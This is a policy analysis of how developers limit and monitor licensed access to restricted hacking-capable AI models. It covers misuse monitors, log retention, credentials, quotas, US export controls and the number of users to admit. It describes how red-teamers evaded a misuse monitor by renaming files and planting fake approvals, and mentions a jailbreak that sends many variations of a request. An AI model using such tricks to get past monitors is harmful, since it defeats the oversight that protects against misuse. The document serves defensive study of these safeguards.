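Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.5% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same error rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks, but at higher error rates of 2.4–3.1%.

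Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real programme would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their harmless conversations were also mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, and their rules forbade the hacking exercises. In a tier that permits writing exploits, the monitor would have much less evidence for telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

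Six people then spent two months trying to beat successive versions of the monitor. They found that renaming files could make related requests look unrelated and delay detection, which led to changes in the design. Some attackers planted fake approvals in their text to convince the monitor that the work was authorised, and the monitor caught 82% of those sessions. Someone using a diverted login could similarly paste in an invented letter of permission from a client. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same trick across accounts.

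Comparing accounts should therefore help against a group that spreads its work over many logins, but it would do little about one stranger who uses one login for normal-looking work.

### When the developer has no logs

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't keep users' conversations, so it can't compare this week's with last week's. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. The promise covers prompts and answers, so a developer may still have sign-in times and usage volumes. But if it discovers a leak, it can't find out what the unlicensed person obtained.

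According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days by default, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. One reason it gives is a jailbreak in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one gets through. Thirty days of records would cover a two-week leak like the one in April, but if a leak came to light after 50 days, the records from the first 20 could already be gone.

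Intermediaries can hide the end user, and they may also leave gaps in the records. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers of Amazon's Bedrock choose for each region whether to keep prompts and outputs. Anthropic closes this gap for Mythos and Fable by withholding them, with some exceptions, from customers who choose to keep nothing.

Keeping the text poses a serious privacy risk. Ana's prompts may contain her clients' passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws, and a store of such prompts from thousands of testers would be extremely valuable to a thief. Banks and law firms may also have legal duties that prevent them from leaving records with a supplier. Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use.

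Both developers have since designed systems in which the customer controls the records and the developer's software searches them. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and can use these to decide whether to act. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The software looks for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials over time. It sends flags to the customer's staff to investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything.

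Sending warnings to the customer should work well when someone has stolen a bank employee's login. The bank can phone the employee and ask whether she is really in Singapore, which Anthropic could not easily do. It also spreads the work, because each new customer brings its own reviewers. But a two-person consultancy may have nobody who can investigate, and a firm that is secretly reselling its access would itself receive the warning about the reselling. OpenAI's version is somewhat safer in that case because OpenAI at least learns how serious the alert is.

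### Two million requests a day

Suppose a programme has 10,000 users who each send 200 requests a day, or two million in total. If monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, it produces 200 false alarms a day. With ten times as many users, it produces 2,000.

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alarm, 200 alarms take 50 hours, or a full day's work for six or seven people. For 2,000 alarms, the developer would need 63 people. It could probably afford them, since ten times as many users should bring in much more revenue, but finding 63 people who can tell an authorised attack from a criminal one would be harder.

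Those reviewers would rarely see a real case. In the earlier example, 10,000 users had 50 leaks a year lasting 14 days each, so about two leaks were live at any moment. If each caused one alarm a day, only about 1% of all alarms would be real. A reviewer who handled 32 alarms a day would see a real one roughly every three days, and might well start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The share of real alarms would stay the same with ten times as many users if leaks also grew tenfold.

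A small shortage of reviewers soon causes long delays. If 220 alarms arrive each day and the team can handle 200, 600 will be waiting after a month, which is three days' work. In the earlier example, the developer had to cut off leaks within about seven hours to stop growth from increasing diverted access-time. With a three-day backlog, a team that handles alarms in the order they arrive would miss that target every time, even if it judged each alarm correctly.

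One false alarm in 10,000 requests may also be optimistic. If the two million requests belong to 100,000 conversations, that rate would affect at most one conversation in 500, or 200 a day. Brown and colleagues' monitor wrongly refused something in 1.5% of harmless conversations, which would mean about 1,500 a day. Their monitor refused requests without human review, so its mistakes would first affect honest users by interrupting their work.

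### What software can take over

Software can do much of this work. If the 200 alarms come from 50 accounts, it can combine them into 50 cases and collect the relevant requests and sign-ins for each. It can also close simple cases, for example when the firm's travel records confirm that Ana is in Singapore.

Software can also challenge the user, for example by asking Ana to touch her physical security key again before continuing. This would delay an honest user by a few seconds but block a thief in another city. With 2,000 false alarms a day among 100,000 users, the average user would face an unnecessary challenge about once every 50 days. Anthropic can already require proof of identity on its ordinary service when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. A security key challenge won't stop a user who willingly sells access,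 because the seller can touch the key for the customer.

People are still needed when a decision depends on facts outside the logs, such as whether a client agreed to a test, or when a mistake could do serious harm. Locking out a hospital's security team during an attack could do more harm than the leak the developer suspected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who review suspicious activity, work out who is behind it where they can, and ban the accounts. Anthropic learns of some cases from partners and public sources, so its own software doesn't find everything.

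### 11.4 million bans

Developers can close accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported more than 16 times as many for the first half of 2026. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
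| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In early 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, so software must have made most of the decisions. The rise in successful appeals may mean the software was making more mistakes, but Anthropic could also have become more lenient, or more of the people who appealed could have had a good case. Most banned users never appealed. Many presumably knew their accounts were fake, but some honest users may have given up.

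These figures cover all Claude users and bans for any violation of its terms, so they are a poor guide to a trusted-access programme. Closing a free account registered with a disposable email address is easy to automate because a mistake does little harm. Careful investigation happens on a much smaller scale. For a study of hackers, Anthropic used 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, or about 16 a week. It found them through both automated safeguards and human investigation.

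Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how long it takes to act after an unauthorized person gains control of an account. The criminals who stole a company's API key used it for about three weeks, about 72 times the seven-hour target.

Human inspectorates have much less information than AI developers. ATF's inspections of risky gun dealers in 2000 covered only about 1.2% of the retail dealers it had counted two years earlier. An AI developer can check every account remotely every day, but it can't see whether a firm's laptops are secure or its former contractors still have logins unless someone visits. If one inspector can visit 100 firms a year, visiting 1,000 licensed firms once every three years would take three or four inspectors, and 10,000 firms would take about 33. A developer could afford that more easily than it could afford to have staff read every alarm, but a former contractor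 could keep a login for up to three years before an inspector visited.

### RUSI's access–risk matrix

No developer will catch every leak quickly, so it also matters how much an outsider can do with each one. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix that rates the risks of different kinds of access. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The matrix covers outside organisations that test models for safety, but some licensed users have similar access.

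The authors rate a risk as high when the kind of access is a main way of carrying out the attack, and as medium when it helps substantially. Four of their risk categories matter most for diversion:

| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Use for real-world harm | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
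| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Use connected tools and systems | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Reach the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Most licensed users only need to send requests and read answers. A developer that limits them to this avoids all the high ratings in the table, although Hurel and colleagues rate jailbreaking as a high risk even at this level. They conclude that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its approval make other threats worse under every kind of access, so developers should always control logins and revocation carefully.

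The matrix's ratings are indicative and don't depend on how many people have access. For stolen credentials, the matrix rates the ability to send requests as medium whether ten people have it or 10,000. The matrix can therefore help a developer decide what access to give each user, but not how many users to admit.

### Logins that expire or stay on one device

Criminals collect credentials in bulk. According to Anthropic, one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. Any key that expired before it was found would be useless to the thief.

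If a firm replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, compared with 30 minutes if keys last an hour. Thirty minutes can be enough to get one exploit, but the key's expiry would interrupt most longer attacks. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud. Short-lived keys don't help if the thief is still inside the firm's network and can collect each new one.

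A hardware-bound credential keeps its secret in a chip that doesn't release it. The device has to prove that it has the chip to use the account, so a copied file is useless on another machine. The developer has to repeat this check while Ana works, or a thief could copy her session after sign-in. Malware on her laptop could still send requests, and Ana could lend the laptop to a friend.

These measures intrude little on privacy, although the developer learns more about which devices people use. Their larger drawback is that they can interrupt legitimate work. An overnight scan stops if its credential expires and nothing renews it, and someone who loses a security key during a cyberattack may be locked out when they most need the model.

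Whole accounts can expire too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* mentions temporary accounts that disable themselves, which auditors use in other industries. If a contractor's account closed automatically on the last day of the contract, no administrator would have to remember to remove it. But if the job overran, the firm would have to ask for an extension, and an administrator who received many requests might start approving them without reviewing them.

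### Quotas

A quota limits how much a stranger can take before anyone notices. With a limit of 300 requests a day, a stranger could make at most 4,200 requests in a 14-day leak, and normally no more than 300 in one that ends within seven hours. A relay that served 12 customers through the same account could give each only 25 requests a day, even if the owner used none.

Quotas work best against people who need many requests, such as resellers and labs that want to copy the model. They do much less against someone who wants one exploit to attack one hospital. They could also slow a defender who has to check thousands of files after a break-in. A developer could raise the limit in an emergency, but a thief can claim an emergency too, so somebody would have to check the claim quickly. Counting requests doesn't require reading them, so quotas intrude on privacy less than most forms of monitoring.

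### Limits on where the model can work

A developer can also limit which parts of a firm can use restricted capabilities. OpenAI, for example, tells firms to keep Daybreak switched off in projects that serve customers. If a firm runs a customer chatbot in one project and tests its own network in another, anyone who steals the chatbot's key still faces the ordinary safeguards. Keeping projects separate mostly adds administrative work, though a firm with dozens of them may be tempted to switch Daybreak on for all.

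A stricter limit would let the model work only on code or systems that the user has proved they control, for instance by putting a developer-specified file on the server. This would stop an outsider with a stolen login from using the model directly on an unrelated hospital's systems. But they could still search the licensed firm's own code for flaws, which may be what they want. They could also get around the limit by copying open-source software that the hospital uses and presenting it as their own.

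This limit would exclude much legitimate work. Independent researchers look for flaws in other people's software, and malware analysts study programs that criminals wrote. A developer could make exceptions for them but would have to vet each one. It would also learn which systems every user was working on, information that many security firms keep confidential.

### Findings instead of access

The strongest limit is to give users the model's results but no direct control of it, as Anthropic does when Mythos scans customers' code through Claude Security. OpenAI says its comparable tool, Daybreak Defense Factory, scans code continuously, investigates findings and prepares patches for people to review.

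Limiting users to a narrow service makes monitoring easier, as well as making a stolen login less useful. A service that only scans code and suggests patches has a narrow range of normal behaviour, so an unexpected request stands out. Suspicious requests are harder to spot when users have direct access to the model, because almost any technical question could be part of someone's job.

A company that wants to repair its own software may lose little under this arrangement, but Ana would lose a lot, because she needs to try an attack, see how the client's defences respond and ask the model what to do next. Customers also have to let the service read their code, and some will refuse. If a security vendor runs the service, it may hold records of unfixed flaws at hundreds of companies, and one break-in at the vendor could expose them all.

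## How many users should be admitted, and who decides?

Neither the US government nor the developers appear to have published a number of licensed users above which a restricted model becomes too risky. In April 2026, the White House opposed giving Claude Mythos Preview to 120 organisations. In June, the government used export law to stop foreigners from using two newer Claude models. Two weeks later it approved more than 100 American institutions for one of them, and four days after that it lifted the controls. The government now helps to choose early users under rules it keeps secret. The best study of Project Glasswing found that its first members disclosed more than twice as many software flaws once they had access, but it did not measure diversion.

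### The White House objection

In April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos Preview. The White House objected, according to The Next Web, because it was worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government. The National Security Agency was already using the model. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

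The worries about computing power and misuse call for different limits. If computing power is short, Anthropic can buy more or give each organisation a quota, but neither would stop a new partner from losing a login. The worry about misuse was understandable so soon after the Discord group's leak, although a smaller partner list might not have prevented that leak.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, roughly twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether the White House had changed its mind.

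### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the same day. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates after classified tests of their hacking ability. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing.

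Another section of the order directs agencies to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. There are thousands of these organisations, so the order encourages a large increase in the number of users while also giving the government a say in choosing them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to join.

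### The June export controls

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or its guarded version on general sale, Fable 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It switched both models off for everyone.

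Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, the American companies Dragos and Cisco, and reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an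 unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Customers also use these models remotely without receiving a copy, and the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so a court may never settle the question.

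The letter used "diversion" to mean more than a leak from a licensed user. The letter's immediate cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5, a public model. Officials also had worries about Mythos, including a China-linked group's alleged access to it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that they thought some partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. That objection is to particular partners and would apply regardless of how many others there were.

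In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in its Annex A and for their foreign employees. Semafor put the number of organisations at more than 100, all American. A French engineer could therefore use the model if she worked at an approved American bank, but not if she worked at an unlisted French one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

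The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In return, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. None of these commitments limits the number of licensed users. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but Spencer Fane notes that the letter includes no criteria for this and no right of appeal.

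The public has little evidence for judging the finding on diversion. Four members of the House of Representatives asked in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what facts supported it and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. S&P Global (2026) reports that a month later, the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

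### The trusted-partner list

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a formal order. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that in late June the company released its new general models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" on the way to wider availability. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress).

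In July, two sources told CNBC that the White House was preparing to decide which organisations could use the newest models. An official replied that participation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to a summary in Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. Both statements could be true, because a company may be legally free to ignore the government's list but still follow it after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

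Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but gave the details only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers would have to keep the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Those logs would help investigators trace a leak. It was unclear which partners would qualify, or whether foreign governments could.

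In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government does not appear to have published who is on the list, how many members it has or what the criteria for joining are, and it is unclear whether all the institutions approved on 26 June are still on it.

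A shared list would make each refusal more serious. A hospital that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI or Google, but if all three used one list, a single mistake could shut it out of all their restricted models. The same list would stop a reseller from trying each developer until one approved him. The government and the developer each have information the other needs, because the government may know about a company's ties to a foreign intelligence service and the developer can see how the company uses its account.

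### What each side wants

The White House's objection in April is the clearest attempt to keep the number of users down. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also wants strict control. In *Under the Radar*, it argues that the US must keep these capabilities away from adversaries and that companies should not put profits ahead of Americans' safety. But it supports early access for vetted defenders, so its main concern is who gets access, not how many. A count of licensed users also leaves out a developer's own staff. The institute warns that they use new models for months before anyone outside does, and it wants the government to have access to those models or regular reports on them.

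In the spring, OpenAI held that a developer should not pick winners and losers, and should admit anyone whose identity and purpose it can verify. The number of users could then grow as fast as the checks allow. This policy gives a small hospital the same chance of access as a large bank, but it relies on the checks to catch people who lie. OpenAI has since become more cautious about the versions of its models with the fewest safeguards.

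Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in stages and hopes eventually to release such models to everyone. Each stage gives defenders time to fix their software and Anthropic time to improve its safeguards. The stages are much less useful for measuring the risk of diversion. If each user had a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of any leak among 50 users in the eight weeks before the June expansion would have been only about 4%, so eight weeks without a leak would have been poor evidence that the programme was ready to grow.

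Others care more about how developers and governments choose users than about how many they choose. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees propose "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on the rules that security researchers follow when they report a flaw. Developers would admit users in phases, under public rules on who is eligible, how to apply, what users must do and what happens if they don't comply. The employees argue that no company knows enough about all the software that critical infrastructure depends on, so private choices will leave gaps. Private choices can also distort competition, because a company with early access can fix flaws that its rivals don't know they have. Comcast operates critical infrastructure and could benefit from such rules, but the argument would apply equally to a small water company.

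The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to the government secretly choosing who gets access. It imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It wants Congress to set the rules and let courts review decisions. Under its proposal, the government could still temporarily restrict a dangerous model.

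Publishing the criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but impostors would also learn what to fake. If the names of licensed users were published too, thieves would know whom to attack. A government could avoid the second risk by publishing the criteria and the number of approved organisations, but not the names.

### What access did for the first Glasswing firms

An argument for admitting more users needs evidence that access helps defenders, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some. Mosk compared 13 large American organisations (the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. He counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month between October 2025 and September 2026, and measured how much more the totals grew for the Glasswing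 firms than for the Chinese firms after the Glasswing firms got access.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month per firm, from an average of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. When Mosk repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. The best evidence that the model was responsible is that the average firm went from reporting about four flaws a month that it had found itself to reporting 32.

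The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They are mostly much smaller, they must report new flaws to a ministry, and they could use Chinese AI models. Mosk therefore also used 26 large non-Chinese firms as a comparison, but only until May, because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June.

| Change at Glasswing firms after access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
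|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6%; not statistically significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7%; not statistically significant | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |

The 40% figure is less certain than the 120% and covers only the first two months after launch, before most of the growth. Anyone using this study to argue for wider access should still mention both.

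The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell, but this may reflect more disclosures rather than fewer attacks. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If disclosures double and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to about 1%. Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws, and he calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. His figures rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise or fall.

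Glasswing also benefited firms that had no licence. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

Software makers fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before, but many flaws were probably still waiting for a fix. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Admitting more users would add to the backlog if they found flaws faster than software makers could fix them.

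The study does not show how many attacks the extra disclosures prevented or whether customers installed the fixes. It does not measure diversion either. If a stranger had used a partner's login for espionage and nobody had noticed, the attack would not appear in the public catalogues of exploited flaws that Mosk used.

### Do rival models make diversion matter less?

If attackers can soon download a model as good as Mythos, a diverted Mythos login will be of little use to them, and the number of licensed users will matter less. Anthropic made a narrower version of this argument in June, when it reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results of the Fable 5 jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

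But matching the results of one jailbreak is much easier than matching Mythos without its guardrails. On ExploitBench, which the US government has used to measure how well models write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in June, scored 21.4. So in the summer, someone with a diverted Mythos login had a considerable advantage over someone with the best free model.

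Anthropic forecast in June that comparable models would arrive within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That period has only just begun. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot said its new model, Kimi K3, came close to Fable and GPT-5.6, but the claim was about general performance. Mythos was also an unusually large advance in hacking, which could take longer to match. An open-weight model may have caught up with Mythos Preview by now, but confirming this would require a newer test of hacking ability.

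If another American developer matched Mythos but also restricted its model, attackers would gain little. This argument depends mostly on when people can run an equally capable model without anyone's approval. Some criminals already prefer open-weight models because they can use them without approval.

Anthropic has also released newer versions of Mythos. Once a free model matches the April version, diverting access to that version does less harm, but a login for the newest version may still give an outsider capabilities months ahead of free models. Even a temporary lead can allow lasting damage. Someone with a diverted login could find a flaw in hospital software in June and steal patient records in July, before a free model could find the same flaw in November.

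The argument therefore supports admitting more users to a restricted model as it ages, but gives much less reason to do so while the model is new.

The government's framework does not restrict Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures officials have considered, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for any resulting breaches. Such a rule might protect those companies' customers, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model and running it abroad.

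### When is the next user worth admitting?

A developer should admit the next user if the defence that user adds is worth more than the expected harm plus the other costs of admitting them, or b > p × h + c. Here b is the value of the added defence, p is the chance that the user's access leaks in a year, h is the average harm from a leak, and c is the other costs, such as computing, vetting and monitoring.

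Suppose p is 0.5%, an average leak does $2 million of damage, and the other costs are $1,000 a year. The next user should then be admitted only if they would add at least $11,000 of defence a year. A hospital that would use the model to prevent $40,000 of damage a year would qualify, but not a consultant who would add only $3,000 because they would mostly search code that other users have already checked. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

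The developers have not published enough to estimate p, and the average harm, h, is just as uncertain. A single leak to a capable attacker could do more damage than hundreds of others combined, so even a long list of mostly harmless leaks might give a poor estimate of h.

Mosk's study helps estimate b, but it measures the average benefit for 13 of the most important software makers in the world. The next user is likely to add less, because fixing a flaw in a local bank's booking system protects only the bank's customers, whereas fixing one in Windows protects hundreds of millions of people. Mosk also estimated that disclosures by the 26 other large firms in his study rose by about 34% after the June expansion, compared with firms barred from Anthropic's models. The margin of error runs from a 10% fall to a doubling, and he could not tell which of the 26 had access because the new partners'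 names are secret.

The other drawbacks of adding a user can grow with the number of users, since one more applicant is harder to vet when reviewers are already overloaded. If the White House was right about computing power, each new user would also slow the model down for the others.

Rival models reduce both the harm a leak would add and the benefit a licence would add. If people could do 90% as much harm with a free model as with the restricted one, a leak would add only $200,000 of damage, and the next user would need to add just $2,000 of defence to be worth admitting. If the free model also gave defenders 90% of the benefit, a licence would add only $300 for the consultant, so she still should not get one. It would add $4,000 for the hospital, which should be admitted.

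The comparison also changes if the developer can offer something other than full access. Suppose the hospital could get $35,000 of its $40,000 benefit from a service that scans its code and returns fixes, with almost no risk of useful access leaking. Full access would then add only $5,000 in benefit, less than the $11,000 it costs in the first example, so the scanning service would be the better choice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a related approach in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and restrict the most dangerous ones to selected defenders. Each capability would then have its own limit on users.

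Whoever decides will not feel all of these harms and benefits equally. A developer earns money from each new user and can make customers pay for some of the harm, so it may admit too many. Officials who expect more blame for a leak than for an attack that wider access would have prevented may admit too few. They may also favour the government's own use of the model, as the White House seemed to do in April. If developers and officials published even rough estimates of p, h and b, outsiders could see where they disagree.
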